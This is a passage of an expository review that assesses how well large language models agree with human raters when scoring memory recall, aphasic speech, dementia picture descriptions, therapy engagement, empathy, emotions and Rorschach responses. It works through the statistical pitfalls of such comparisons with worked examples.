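Van Genugten and Schacter also checked whether the model confused the two kinds of content, by correlating its external total with the human internal count and its internal total with the human external count. They expected correlations near zero. A perfect model would reproduce the correlation between the two human counts, which need not be zero, but the check is still useful because a model that only responded to length would fail it. Most of the correlations were small, but for the memories cued by music they were 0.29 and 0.34. Many of those transcripts had little punctuation, so the software could not find the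 ends of sentences. When the researchers punctuated 100 of them by hand, the first correlation fell to 0.03 and the second to 0.27.

Welch, Schelkun and colleagues (2025), in *Rich autobiographical memory recall benefits from both novelty and similarity*, used GPT-4 both to divide descriptions of events into meaningful chunks and to label each chunk as episodic or not. For two weeks, 41 people typed descriptions of three events a day, and about two weeks later they recalled a third of those events from the titles they had given them. Three human raters also divided and labeled 657 descriptions, about 30 percent of the full set. The human and GPT-4 counts of episodic details correlated at 0.71.

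The two sets of counts correlate at 0.71, which means they share only half their variance, though Welch and colleagues treat this as validation. They do not report how well the three people agreed, so readers can't tell how much of the shortfall is human error. A correlation between totals also cannot show whether GPT-4 and the humans picked out the same details.

On these figures, GPT-4 did no better than the much smaller trained model, although short typed diary entries are not directly comparable to memories that people spent minutes describing. However, GPT-4 does separate the types of detail, which researchers need if they want to count places, times and perceptions individually.

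### Matching totals without matching details

Suppose a human and an LLM rater score eight details from an invented memory of a picnic.

| Detail | Human | Model |
|---|---|---|
| We arrived at noon | internal | internal |
| Anna dropped the cake | internal | internal |
| I felt sorry for her | internal | external |
| We left early | internal | external |
| We go to that lake every summer | external | internal |
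| The water is always freezing | external | internal |
| Anna is a nurse | external | external |
| Sorry, where was I? | external | external |
| **Internal total** | **4** | **4** |

The totals are identical, but the raters agree on only four of the eight details. Because each rater labels half the details internal, we would expect that much agreement by chance, so kappa is 0. If every memory were scored this way, the totals would correlate perfectly even though the model did no better than chance at identifying which details belonged to the event.

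Length can produce a high correlation too. Here are invented totals for five people whose memories differ in length.

| Person | Words | Human count | Model count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 7 | 4 |
| B | 200 | 9 | 12 |
| C | 300 | 13 | 15 |
| D | 400 | 19 | 18 |
| E | 500 | 27 | 26 |

The two counts correlate at 0.95. But both rise by about five details per hundred words, and a partial correlation shows what remains once length is taken out:

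partial r = (r(HM) − r(HW) × r(MW)) / √[(1 − r(HW)²) × (1 − r(MW)²)]

The human's count of details correlates with the number of words in the memory at 0.973, and the model's count does at 0.981. The product of these correlations is 0.954, the same as the correlation between the two counts, so the partial correlation between the counts, controlling for length, is zero. Person A gave two more details than expected for the length of the memory by the human's count, but one fewer than expected by the model's.

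Van Genugten and Schacter suspected a problem of this kind in an earlier program by Peters and colleagues, which predicted detail counts from 83 features of the text. Word count significantly predicted both internal and general factual details, so the program was presumably counting some details of one kind as the other. Welch and colleagues do not report how well a word count would have matched their human raters. If it had also reached 0.71, GPT-4's sorting would not have improved the totals.

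To test agreement on units, researchers can compare the two raters' labels detail by detail and report kappa. If the raters divided the text differently, comparing the label on each word avoids having to match up the details. To test for the effect of length, researchers can report the partial correlation alongside the ordinary one, as well as the correlation for word count alone. Some researchers adjust the score itself for how much each person talks. *Do questionnaires reflect their purported cognitive functions?*, for example, uses internal details as a percentage of all details.

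Adjusting for length can also remove real differences in memory, since a person who remembers more has more to say. Totals can therefore still be useful when the partial correlation is low, but they add little information beyond a word count. Raters of Rorschach inkblot responses can likewise agree on totals but not on items, and talkativeness can also affect depression scores.

### Retelling a set story

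Recall is easier to score when everyone has heard the same story, because researchers can list its parts in advance. In *Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives* (2023), an LLM scored recall against a story already divided into clauses, and the researchers prepared a separate 19-clause story to compare the LLM's scoring with that of humans. A fixed list lets researchers compare two raters clause by clause without first agreeing on where the details begin and end.

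Clinics use similar tests to look for memory problems. In *Automated Scoring of Narrative Recall Assessments Using Large Language Models*, Kleiman, Rader and colleagues (2025) studied 28 people, half of whom had mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that falls short of dementia. Each person retold a standard passage, the Craft Story, immediately and again after a delay. GPT-4o scored corrected transcripts using the same criteria as the human raters. Its scores correlated with theirs at 0.654 for immediate recall and 0.655 for delayed recall. With 28 people, the 95 percent interval for the immediate recall correlation runs from 0.37 to 0.83.

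Kleiman and colleagues describe the LLM and the human raters as comparably reliable, with ICCs of 0.580 and 0.574. Both figures are low for a test with a fixed answer key, so matching the human raters is weak evidence that the LLM is reliable. Both are also for the average of several ratings. If each average used two ratings, the ICCs for a single rating would be only about 0.41 and 0.40.

They also tested how well the scores separated the two groups, using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen healthy person scores better than a randomly chosen patient. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For immediate recall, the AUC was 0.765 for the LLM's scores and 0.638 for the humans'. For delayed recall, it was 0.662 for the LLM's and 0.747 for the humans'. With 14 people in each group, differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

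An LLM rater makes it easy to rescore old transcripts under new rules. Kleiman and colleagues wrote a second set of questions that separated general answers from specific ones, and the AUC for immediate recall rose to 0.798. They tested the new questions on the same 28 people, so the gain may not hold in other people. They consider the method not ready for clinics because the model sometimes invented content and its scores varied between runs.

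Hasanli, Ismayilzada and colleagues (2026), in *Computational methods can significantly predict humans' scoring of story recall details*, compared how humans, GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and an older rule-based program scored retellings by about 255 young and older adults. All the methods came close to the human scores for word-for-word recall. The rule-based program failed on gist (the right idea in other words) and on distortions (clear errors), while the LLMs' scores correlated moderately with the humans'. The LLMs were therefore most useful for gist and distortions, which take some understanding to score, but they were less accurate on these than on word-for-word recall. Changing the prompt made little difference.

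Panela, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Event segmentation applications in large language model enabled automated recall assessments*, estimated recall without counting details. They had LLMs divide stories of about 1,500 words into events, turned each event and each person's recall into vectors, and used the similarity between the vectors to estimate how much the person remembered. This method is quick and needs no list of details. But vector similarity is a loose standard, as the older work on coherence showed, and a retelling of a theft that swaps the thief and the victim could still score as very similar to the original.

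### Informative speech in aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, often from a stroke. Someone with aphasia may talk at length but convey little, so therapists want to measure how much information gets across. One method is to list a story's main concepts, the statements that make up its gist, and check whether a retelling includes each one accurately and completely.

*Large Language Models' Ability to Assess Main Concepts in Story Retelling* (2025) compares GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B with human raters on this task. Ninety-six people with aphasia retold eight short stories and discussed them with conversation partners, who then retold them too. Speech-recognition software transcribed the 1,760 retellings. The study reports strong correlations between each model's scores and the humans', and concludes that all three models are reliable. However, each retelling received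 one composite score, and two composites can match even if the model and the human credited different concepts. The partners would also usually have given fuller retellings than the people with aphasia, and a wide range of ability raises correlations.

In *Do LLMs Reliably Identify Correct Information Units in Aphasic Discourse?*, Pittman, Medina-Santos and colleagues (2026) tested agreement on individual units. A correct information unit is a word that is intelligible, accurate, relevant and informative about the picture the speaker is describing. Fillers, false starts and repetitions do not count. Two trained raters marked every word in 16 descriptions of a picture in which a man climbs a tree to rescue a cat. Their counts per transcript correlated at 0.985, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

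Four small open-weight models then marked the words, with and without worked examples. One of them, Phi-3-mini, gave such erratic results that the researchers set it aside. They scored the others mainly by F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's marked words that the humans also marked) and recall (the share of the humans' marked words that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

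The last column of the table is recall divided by precision. The bottom row shows the scores a rater would get by marking every word, given that the humans marked 65.5 percent of them.

| Rater | F1 | Kappa | Words marked per 100 marked by humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no examples | 0.620 | 0.196 | 65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fixed examples | 0.817 | 0.189 | 134 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no examples | 0.385 | 0.125 | 29 |
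| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed examples | 0.782 | 0.270 | 112 |
| Mistral-7B, no examples | 0.549 | 0.134 | 59 |
| Mistral-7B, fixed examples | 0.776 | 0.220 | 123 |
| Every word marked | 0.792 | 0 | 153 |

Pittman and colleagues conclude that worked examples made the models viable. The F1 figures are weaker support for this than they seem, because marking every word would have scored higher than two of the three models and close to the third. Llama's kappa did not improve with examples. The model went from marking too few words to marking too many, which gives a higher F1 when most words are informative. Qwen's and Mistral's kappas improved but remained low. A simple classifier that the researchers trained on part of the same data reached a kappa of 0.300.

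These kappas aren't comparable with the human figure of 0.985, which is a correlation between totals. The two raters' agreement on individual words, which the study does not report, could be much lower.

Agreement also varied with the severity of the aphasia. With fixed examples, F1 ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 for people with mild aphasia and from 0.58 to 0.88 for speakers without aphasia. F1 was lowest for moderate aphasia, where the models marked as informative many words that the humans had rejected. A therapist using these counts would overestimate how well such patients communicate. Part of the drop may occur because F1 falls when informative words are rarer. A model that marked every word as informative would score 0.79 if 65.5 percent of the words were informative, but 0.57 if 40 percent were. The sample contained only 11 words from speakers with severe aphasia, too few to draw conclusions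 about that group.

The design may have made the task harder than necessary. The models received the transcripts in pieces of about 16 words, so they often could not detect that a speaker had already mentioned the cat. They were also small enough to run on a single graphics card, and a larger model might do better.

### Picture descriptions and dementia

The best-known picture of this kind is the Cookie Theft, in which children steal cookies while a sink overflows behind their mother. Researchers use it to look for signs of dementia. In *Enhancing dementia and cognitive decline detection with large language models*, Chlasta, Struzik and Wójcik (2025) had GPT-4o score descriptions for content accuracy, fluency, grammar, organisation and awareness of key details. They combined these scores with ratings of two word-listing tasks and with measurements of the sound to predict diagnoses and scores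 on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a 30-point test of cognitive function.

The prompt asks GPT-4o to evaluate the person's cognitive capabilities on a scale from 0 for "full mental capabilities" to 10 for "heavy dementia". These end points, or anchors, turn a score for grammar into a partial diagnosis. A healthy man who learned English late might describe everything in the picture in broken sentences. His grammar would score badly on a scale from "no errors" to "errors in every sentence", but he might score well on the dementia scale because his mistakes do not suggest dementia. A woman who speaks in perfect sentences but leaves out half the picture might get a poor grammar score on the dementia scale because her description as a whole suggests dementia.

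This matters a great deal if researchers want to know which aspects of speech change in dementia, because the prompt partly builds in a relation between the "grammar" score and the diagnosis, and a halo effect could raise or lower all five feature scores together. It matters less if they only want to predict the diagnosis, since a model's guess at it may be a useful input.

The direction of the scale is also unclear. Chlasta and colleagues first say that 0 means full mental capabilities, but later in the same paragraph they say that 0 is the worst score and 10 the best. The prompt itself could mean that the dementia scale applies only to the summary score, leaving the direction for the separate features up to GPT-4o. The researchers interpret the grammar and content scores as evidence that preserved abilities count against a classification of dementia, which makes sense only if high scores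 are good. They do not settle the question by comparing the feature scores with human ratings.

The best model for predicting MMSE scores came 10th of 80 entries in a competition, with a typical error of 2.8 points. That result is weak evidence about the LLM's ratings, because the model also used the sound recordings. In the classifier for diagnoses, the researchers attribute 13.5 percent of the predictive power to the LLM features and 75.7 percent to the sound.

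In *AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description*, Xu, Kadambi and colleagues (2026) gave the models clearer instructions. Their prompt defines seven qualities, includes five worked examples and requires a quotation to support each score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores, where higher means greater impairment, had correlations of −0.39 to −0.65 with the MMSE. A classifier based on these scores correctly classified 85 percent of 48 people as having or not having Alzheimer's disease.

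But this scale also runs from "normal" to "severe", which clearly affects the scores for mental state language, or how far speakers infer what the characters think and feel. GPT-4o gave healthy people an average of 2.24, where 2 means moderate impairment and 3 means severe. Speech-language pathologists who reviewed Claude's ratings explained that the usual instruction is to describe everything in the picture, so a healthy person has no reason to mention what the mother is thinking. They also objected that Claude treated informal words such as "outta" as signs of impairment.

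Eight of these clinicians rated their agreement with Claude's explanations at 3.99 out of 5 on average. But they could see the patient's diagnosis and MMSE score, which may have made explanations that fitted the diagnosis seem more convincing.

Researchers can keep the diagnosis out of the score by giving the model a list of the people, objects and actions in the picture and asking which ones the speaker mentions, with a quotation for each. A human can check every answer against the transcript, and the researchers can then test whether people with dementia mention fewer of the items.

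## Emotion, empathy and engagement in clinical conversations

Researchers cannot check an LLM's rating of a patient's commitment to therapy or the warmth of a doctor's reply in the way they can check a transcript for the mention of a hat. They have to compare the rating with another person's judgement, which depends on whom they ask. *Development and validation of large language model rating scales* (Eberhardt, Vehlen and colleagues, 2025) found that patients' and therapists' ratings of their working relationship at a clinic in Trier correlated at only 0.42.

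In *Automated Working Alliance Assessment in Psychological Counseling Using Gemini and XGBoost*, the model could use all seven points of a scale, but the trained human raters could use only 1, 4 and 7 because people struggled to make finer distinctions consistently. The human ratings therefore cannot show whether the difference between a 5 and a 6 from the model is meaningful.

### An engagement scale without human raters

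Eberhardt and colleagues set out to measure engagement without observers. Engagement here means how far patients invest in their therapy and feel connected to it. Software transcribed 1,131 German therapy sessions with 155 patients, making about 27 errors per hundred words. ChatGPT drafted 120 items based on a published theory of engagement, each to be rated from 0 to 100. The researchers split the transcripts into 4,574 segments, and Llama 3.1 8B rated each segment on each item separately. The roughly 549,000 ratings took about 60 hours on the clinic's own computer.

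From the 120 items, the researchers then dropped those whose scores were badly distributed or did not correlate with the rest. They kept the eight that correlated most strongly with questionnaires completed by patients and therapists. Three of the eight items mention homework, and most of the others concern exercises or changes in behaviour. The theory also covers the patient's bond with the therapist, but none of the items does. The scale is therefore closer to a measure of how much patients work on their therapy between sessions, as far as this comes up in conversation. Even a committed patient might score low if her therapist sets no homework.

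The scale's omega was 0.953. Omega is the share of variance in the total score that comes from a factor common to all the items:

ω = (Σλ)² / [(Σλ)² + Σθ]

Here λ is an item's loading, or how strongly it reflects the common factor, and θ is the part of its variance that the factor leaves unexplained. On average the factor explained 71.5 percent of an item's variance. If all eight items were equally good, omega would be

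64 × 0.715 / (64 × 0.715 + 8 × 0.285) = 45.76 / 48.04 = 0.953

One model produced all these answers by reading the same words eight times, each time with a similar question. If the software attributes a therapist's enthusiastic remarks about the homework to the patient, all eight scores for that segment may rise together, and omega counts the rise as reliable variance. The researchers had also discarded any item that correlated with the total at less than 0.70, so a high omega was almost guaranteed. Omega does not show whether another model or a human would give similar scores, or whether the scores are accurate. In Lin's depression ratings, accuracy was unrelated to internal consistency.

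Eberhardt and colleagues also tested whether a single factor could explain the correlations among the eight items. The typical gap between the observed correlations and those the one-factor model predicts (SRMR) was 0.022, well under the usual limit of 0.08. Two other statistics, CFI and TLI, compare the model with one in which the items are unrelated. They were 0.968 and 0.956, where anything above 0.90 is acceptable. The weak result was the RMSEA, which measures misfit per degree of freedom:

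RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

In this formula χ² is the total misfit, N the sample size and df the degrees of freedom. Eight items have 28 correlations and the model uses eight loadings to explain them, which leaves 20 degrees of freedom. The RMSEA was 0.108, above the limit of 0.08, and it rose to 0.135 when the researchers chose the items on two-thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest. They cite a simulation study in which the RMSEA exaggerated misfit in models with few degrees of freedom. The misfit may also arise because the three homework items share something that the other five lack. The good CFI and TLI are weak evidence against this, because they compare the model with one in which the items are unrelated, and that model fits very badly when the items correlate so strongly.

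The relations with questionnaires are more informative.

| Questionnaire | Filled in by | Correlation with the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation for therapy | patient | 0.41 |
| Working relationship | patient | 0.38 |
| Coping with problems | patient | 0.34 |
| Working relationship | therapist | 0.41 |
| Effort between sessions | therapist | 0.39 |
| Symptoms at session 25 | patient | −0.30 |

The scale's scores correlated with patients' and therapists' questionnaire ratings about as strongly as those ratings correlated with each other. However, the researchers had used the same questionnaires to choose the scale's items, which inflates the correlations. The relations remained statistically significant in patients whose data were not used to choose the items, though some only barely. For symptoms, the 95 percent interval for the regression coefficient ran from −0.344 to −0.009. Testing on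 held-out patients also cannot show how the scale would relate to a new measure of engagement.

The best evidence for the scale comes from changes within the same patient. After sessions in which patients scored above their own average, they reported coping better, and their therapists reported more effort between sessions. Stable differences between patients, such as how talkative they are, cannot explain this. But nobody rated the same transcripts by hand, so the study cannot show how closely Llama's ratings would match a trained observer's.

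### Where experts agree about empathy

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, collected expert ratings of 200 conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. The conversations were typed, so the models and the human raters had the same evidence. Three communication experts, a larger group of online workers and three LLMs answered 21 questions from four rating schemes about the support. The LLMs performed similarly to one another, and the main results are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

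Kumar and colleagues measured agreement by weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement in proportion to the square of its size. On a five-point scale, a one-point gap counts a sixteenth as much as a four-point gap. The table shows some of the questions. The expert column gives the lowest and highest values among the three pairs of experts, and the last column compares Gemini with the experts' median rating.

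| Quality rated | Expert with expert | Gemini with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring the person's experiences | 0.74–0.84 | 0.76 |
| Giving practical advice | 0.69–0.81 | 0.74 |
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.62–0.73 | 0.86 |
| Validating emotions | 0.25–0.58 | 0.63 |
| Demonstrating understanding | 0.37–0.47 | 0.59 |
| Empathy, as a single question | 0.51–0.62 | 0.35 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.35–0.51 | 0.17 |

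The experts agreed more about visible behaviour, such as asking a question or giving advice, than about whether the supporter had shown understanding. Gemini mostly did well on the same questions, with a median kappa of 0.60, compared with 0.58 between experts. The online workers' median agreement with the experts was 0.33, and they usually gave higher ratings. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) summarises the result as models judging empathy "almost as well as human experts".

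That is too generous for the last two rows. Gemini did much worse than any pair of experts at recognising when a supporter had dismissed someone's emotions, which a service using an LLM to monitor its counsellors would especially want to catch. Gemini also did poorly when a single question covered empathy as a whole, and its good results mostly come from narrower questions.

The experts' ratings were an imperfect reference. In one scheme, the ratings on eight of the nine questions were more than 90 percent predictable from the other ratings, so the experts barely distinguished making someone feel "validated" from making them feel "accepted". The experts had also received little or no training in the schemes. Kumar and colleagues therefore treat the agreement between experts as a lower bound on what experts could achieve, which makes it an easier target for the models.

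For six questions, the people who had asked for support also rated how the reply made them feel. The experts' ratings agreed with theirs at a median kappa of 0.11, compared with 0.33 for the online workers. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the online workers' higher agreement may arise because they and the support-seekers both tend to rate generously. Still, even if a model reproduced the experts' ratings perfectly, its ratings would be a poor measure of whether these people felt understood.

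### Leaving one rater out

The experts' kappa of 0.58 measures agreement between pairs of experts, whereas Gemini's 0.60 measures agreement with the median of all three. If we treat the kappas as correlations and the median as an average, a fourth expert as good as the others would agree with the median at about 0.68, which is higher than Gemini's 0.60.

*Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* reports a similar comparison for a trained model. The model's scores correlated at 0.82 with a best estimate of each person's need for support, while two psychotherapists' ratings correlated with each other at 0.78. The researchers corrected the 0.82 for the therapists' reliability of 0.73, which raised it to 0.96. But if the best estimate pools both therapists' ratings, its reliability is about 0.84 and the corrected correlation is only 0.89.

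In a leave-one-rater-out comparison, researchers also calculate how well each human rater agrees with the average of the other human raters. This gives a range of human performance to compare with the model's.

*Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (Hasan, Epstein and colleagues, 2026) used the method to test ten combinations of OpenAI models and settings. The transcripts came from an earlier trial in which clinicians talked with actors playing a patient with advanced cancer. The actors had rated the clinicians on three skills: empowering the patient, being explicit and showing empathy. Four professional patient-actors had also rated them from video. The best configuration gave GPT-5.4 only the transcript and the raters' rubric.

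| Rater | Compared with the average of | Correlation | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | all five human sources | 0.76 | 0.746 |
| Actors in the conversations | the four video raters | 0.68 | 0.633 |
| Video rater 1 | the other four sources | 0.81 | 0.780 |
| Video rater 2 | the other four sources | 0.63 | 0.596 |
| Video rater 3 | the other four sources | 0.83 | 0.744 |
| Video rater 4 | the other four sources | 0.64 | 0.638 |

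GPT-5.4's ICC is within the range of the human raters' and higher than that of three of the five sources. GPT-5.4 had a slight advantage because it was compared with five sources rather than four. When Hasan and colleagues left out the actors' ratings, its ICC fell to 0.702, still within the human range.

The ICC of 0.746 measures absolute agreement, but the researchers first rescaled each human rater's scores so that the rater's lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. After rescaling, a strict rater who used only 1 to 3 and a lenient one who used only 3 to 5 could look identical. The ICC therefore does not show that the model would give a clinician the same raw score as a human would.

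The overall score also obscures GPT-5.4's weak correlation with the human average for being explicit, which was 0.43, compared with 0.80 for empowering the patient and 0.67 for empathy. Hasan and colleagues then used the model to score 59 clinicians and students in two practice conversations each, with 24 scenarios to choose from. Scores for empowering and empathy rose in the second conversation, while scores for being explicit hardly changed. The participants may not have improved at being explicit, or the model may have failed to detect an improvement.

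Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn leave-one-out comparison into a formal test. On each transcript, they compare the model and the removed rater with the same remaining raters. Suppose the removed rater is Anna. The model comes closer than she does to the other raters on 40 of 100 transcripts, she comes closer on 30, and they tie on 30. Ties count for both, so the model does at least as well as Anna on 70 percent of transcripts, and she does at least as well as the model on 60 percent.

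The test allows the model to do somewhat worse, because human ratings cost more. With an allowance of 10 percentage points,

t = (0.70 − 0.60 + 0.10) / 0.083 = 2.4

where 0.083 is the standard error of the difference. This is statistically significant, so the model beats Anna. It passes the test if it beats at least half the raters, after a correction for testing several of them. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 examples. On nine of their ten datasets, at least one LLM passed with some prompt. A model can pass while doing slightly worse than people, and passing does not rule out an error that all the raters share.

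### Emotions in therapy

In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) had a model score each client utterance from 1 to 5 on nine emotions, and averaged three runs. Six trained students rated 450 of the same utterances. GPT-4o-mini did poorly on three emotions that are very important in therapy, with ICCs of 0.45 for fear, 0.47 for anxiety and 0.49 for depression. The researchers switched to Gemini 3.5 Flash for the emotion ratings, which raised the ICCs to 0.71, 0.75 and 0.66.

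Chen and colleagues set the model's ICCs beside the students', and the two look much alike. But these ICCs, like those in the o3-mini study of psychosis risk, describe an average of several ratings. With k ratings in the average (probably six for the students, and two for the model with the students), the figure for a single rating is

single ICC = ICC / [k − (k − 1) × ICC]

| Emotion | Students, as reported | Students, single | Gemini with students, as reported | Gemini with students, single |
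|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Anxiety | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Fear | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Depression | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

If that reading is right, the six students agreed poorly with one another, and only their average was a fairly reliable reference. A typical student's depression ratings would correlate at about 0.44 with the average of the other five. Gemini's correlated at 0.60 with the average of all six, so it probably did better than one student. However, the researchers chose Gemini because it did best on these same utterances. They also selected utterances to balance the labels, which makes agreement easier than in an ordinary session, where most emotions are absent most of the time. Chen and colleagues also point out that the students were not clinicians.

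In the models' ratings of 119,233 client utterances, clients expressed slightly more sadness, anxiety, fear and depression after an empathic reply from the therapist (standardised coefficient 0.118). The models saw some of the preceding dialogue when rating emotion, so a therapist's sympathetic words about sadness might have raised the client's sadness score.

Lalk, Targan and colleagues (2025), in *Employing large language models for emotion detection in psychotherapy transcripts*, took the older approach of training a model on labelled examples. They used 54,000 Reddit comments, labelled for 27 emotions and a neutral category and machine-translated into German. The human labellers agreed with one another at kappas of only 0.33 to 0.47, depending on the emotion, so the model learned from noisy labels. It reproduced those labels only moderately well, with an average kappa of 0.42.

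Even so, when Lalk and colleagues applied the model to 553 therapy sessions, its scores predicted patients' own symptom ratings with a correlation of 0.50. One likely reason is that sessions averaged 422 patient sentences, so many errors on single sentences cancelled out. The scores therefore carry information about distress, but the individual labels could not be checked because nobody labelled emotions in the therapy transcripts. The correlation with patients' ratings of the therapeutic relationship was much weaker, at 0.20.

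### A contrary result in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) is a progressive disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Patients eventually face decisions about feeding tubes and breathing support, and their doctors need to know how worried they are. In *Feasibility study on a noninvasive assessment of ALS patient emotional state*, Garbey, Lesport and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to rate patients' worry from transcripts of clinic visits. They submitted each transcript twice, a few days apart, and compared the models' ratings with those of the neurologist who had seen the patient.

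The models did not reliably reproduce their own scores. For each visit, each model rated anxiety about breathing, mobility, nutrition and money on a scale from 0 to 3. Garbey and colleagues report that two runs differed by more than 2 points on at least one question for 20 percent of Claude's results, 40 percent of ChatGPT's and 80 percent of Gemini's. Taken literally, a difference that large is a change from no anxiety to extreme anxiety or the reverse.

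Garbey and colleagues also measured the Euclidean distance between sets of four scores. The models' scores were about 2 away from the neurologist's, equivalent to a one-point difference on every question. Two runs of the same model were about as far apart. They conclude that nobody should rely on unsupervised LLMs to report on these patients' emotions.

Random variation probably explains only part of the disagreement with the neurologist. If two runs with independent errors are 2 apart, each run contributes 2 to their squared distance of 4. Averaging the two runs reduces the random contribution to 1, while the average's squared distance from the neurologist is about 4. Chance would then account for roughly a quarter of this squared distance, and averaging many more runs would still leave a distance of about 1.7.

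One possible source of the rest is the prompt, a single sentence that asked for the patient's "anxiety" with no definition beyond "mild", "moderate" and "extreme". The neurologist rated "concern" from 1 to 4, and Garbey and colleagues themselves insist that concern about a specific physical decline differs from anxiety. They do not mention aligning the two scales. If they compared the raw numbers, a model that agreed perfectly with the neurologist about every patient would still score one point too low on each of the four questions, a distance of exactly 2.

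*Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Li and colleagues of 859 text-based counselling sessions. In that study, detailed scoring guidelines raised the models' correlations with human ratings by an average of 24 percent. GPT-4's correlation rose by 76 percent on a question about whether client and counsellor liked each other.

The neurologist also had evidence that the models lacked, having heard the patient's voice, asked the questions and known the patient's physical state. The ratings deliberately combined all of this. No second clinician rated the visits, so we don't know how much two neurologists would have differed. Hasan and colleagues' model also worked from transcripts alone, but its reference ratings were averages from several people who used the same rubric as the model.

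None of this explains why each model's ratings differed between the two runs. Garbey and colleagues submitted the prompts in separate conversations and did not name the model versions. They intended to use the same version both times, but they note that providers release new versions every few weeks or months.

Yim, Muran and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem with the ChatGPT app in *Exploring the application of large language models in coding the experiencing scale*. They asked it to rate, on a seven-point scale, how deeply patients engaged with their feelings in 79 transcripts from the scale's training manual. GPT-4o with seven worked examples reached an ICC of 0.77 for the patient's most common level in one phase of the study and 0.57 in the next. They suggest that the choice of examples, changes to the app and chance variation all contributed to the drop. By contrast, Eberhardt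 and colleagues ran a fixed model at temperature zero, and Chen and colleagues recorded the exact versions and averaged three runs.

The choice of model probably matters less than the ranking in the ALS study implies. Gemini was the least consistent model in that study, but one Gemini model came close to the experts on most questions about empathy and another was the best rater of emotions in therapy. Garbey and colleagues also compared the models with the neurologist only in their first group of 14 patients, all at an early stage of the disease, so 20 percent is about three people. Percentages based on so few patients could change considerably in a larger study, though the small sample is unlikely to explain jumps from one end of the scale to the other.

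## A full validation: coding morbid content in Rorschach responses

The engagement scale from Trier correlated with patients' questionnaires, but nobody had rated the same sessions by hand. Many other studies compared a model only with human raters. Low (2026) observes that when researchers use language models to assess psychological qualities, they generally do not test the models for the kinds of reliability and validity they expect of a questionnaire. *Evaluating LLM-Based Coders in Psychological Assessment* (Pimentel and Meyer, 2026, in *Assessment*) tested one narrow rating against both human codes and an outside measure, and set out the procedure as a framework for other researchers.

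The rating comes from the Rorschach test, in which a person looks at ten inkblots and says what each might be. Coders mark a response as morbid if it describes something as dead, injured, damaged or gloomy. "A butterfly with a torn wing" and "a sad old tree" would count. The person's score is the number of morbid responses.

Psychologists have long disagreed about the validity of Rorschach scores. *The Validity of the Rorschach and the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory* reanalysed an influential set of studies and found that the Rorschach explained 8 to 13 percent of the variance in the outcomes it should relate to, compared with 23 to 30 percent for the MMPI, a standard personality questionnaire. If an LLM coded responses exactly as people do, its scores would relate just as weakly to those outcomes.

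### Sixty responses, then 2,176

Pimentel and Meyer first compared models on a development set of 60 responses, balanced between morbid and non-morbid. They studied the errors and revised the prompt to prevent them. Then they froze the prompt and ran it three times on 2,176 responses from 84 patients. About 5 percent of these responses were morbid.

Balancing the first set saves a great deal of work, because sixty responses drawn at random would include only about three morbid ones, too few to show which kinds a model misses. But results can be much better on a balanced set than on ordinary records. If a model detects 80 percent of morbid responses and wrongly marks 5 percent of the others, about 94 percent of the responses it marks will be morbid in a set that is half morbid, compared with about 46 percent in ordinary records.

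| | Balanced set of 60 | 2,176 ordinary responses |
|---|---|---|
| Morbid responses detected | 24 of 30 | 87 of 109 |
| Other responses wrongly marked | 1 or 2 of 30 | 103 of 2,067 |
| Share of marked responses that are morbid | 94% | 46% |
| Kappa | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The model's error rates are the same in both columns, but ordinary records contain about nineteen non-morbid responses for every morbid one, so even a low rate of false alarms produces more wrong marks than right ones. A researcher who stopped after the first stage would miss this.

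Freezing the prompt matters because each revision fits it more closely to the examples at hand. A sentence in the prompt that corrects two errors among 60 responses may cause twenty among 2,000. If researchers keep revising the prompt while looking at the second set, they have no unseen responses left for detecting such errors. The Mannheim study of psychiatric interviews had this weakness.

Sixty responses are also too few to rank similar models. A model that detects 27 of 30 morbid responses may be no better than one that detects 24. The first stage can rule out a poor model, but the evidence for the remaining model has to come from the second stage. That evidence holds only while the provider keeps the same model version available.

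### Agreement on single responses

A model that never used the morbid content code would classify 95 percent of the 2,176 responses correctly, but it would give every patient a score of zero. Its kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, would also be 0.

Pimentel and Meyer's model reached a kappa of 0.72 to 0.74 with the human codes. If exactly 5 percent of responses were morbid and the model used the code as often as the human coders did, a kappa of 0.73 would correspond to roughly these counts:

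| | Model: morbid | Model: not morbid |
|---|---|---|
| Human: morbid | 81 | 28 |
| Human: not morbid | 28 | 2,039 |

The model and the human coders agree on 97 percent of responses. However, the model misses about a quarter of the responses that the humans coded as morbid, and about a quarter of those it marks as morbid were not coded that way by the humans.

By a common convention, a kappa from 0.60 to 0.74 is "good", but codes with many errors can still reach that range. In *An Examination of Interrater Reliability for Scoring the Rorschach Comprehensive System*, Meyer, Hilsenroth and colleagues (2002) used a computer to replace the codes for 30 percent of the responses in 57 patients' records with random wrong ones. For morbid content, the kappa between the original and altered codes was 0.72.

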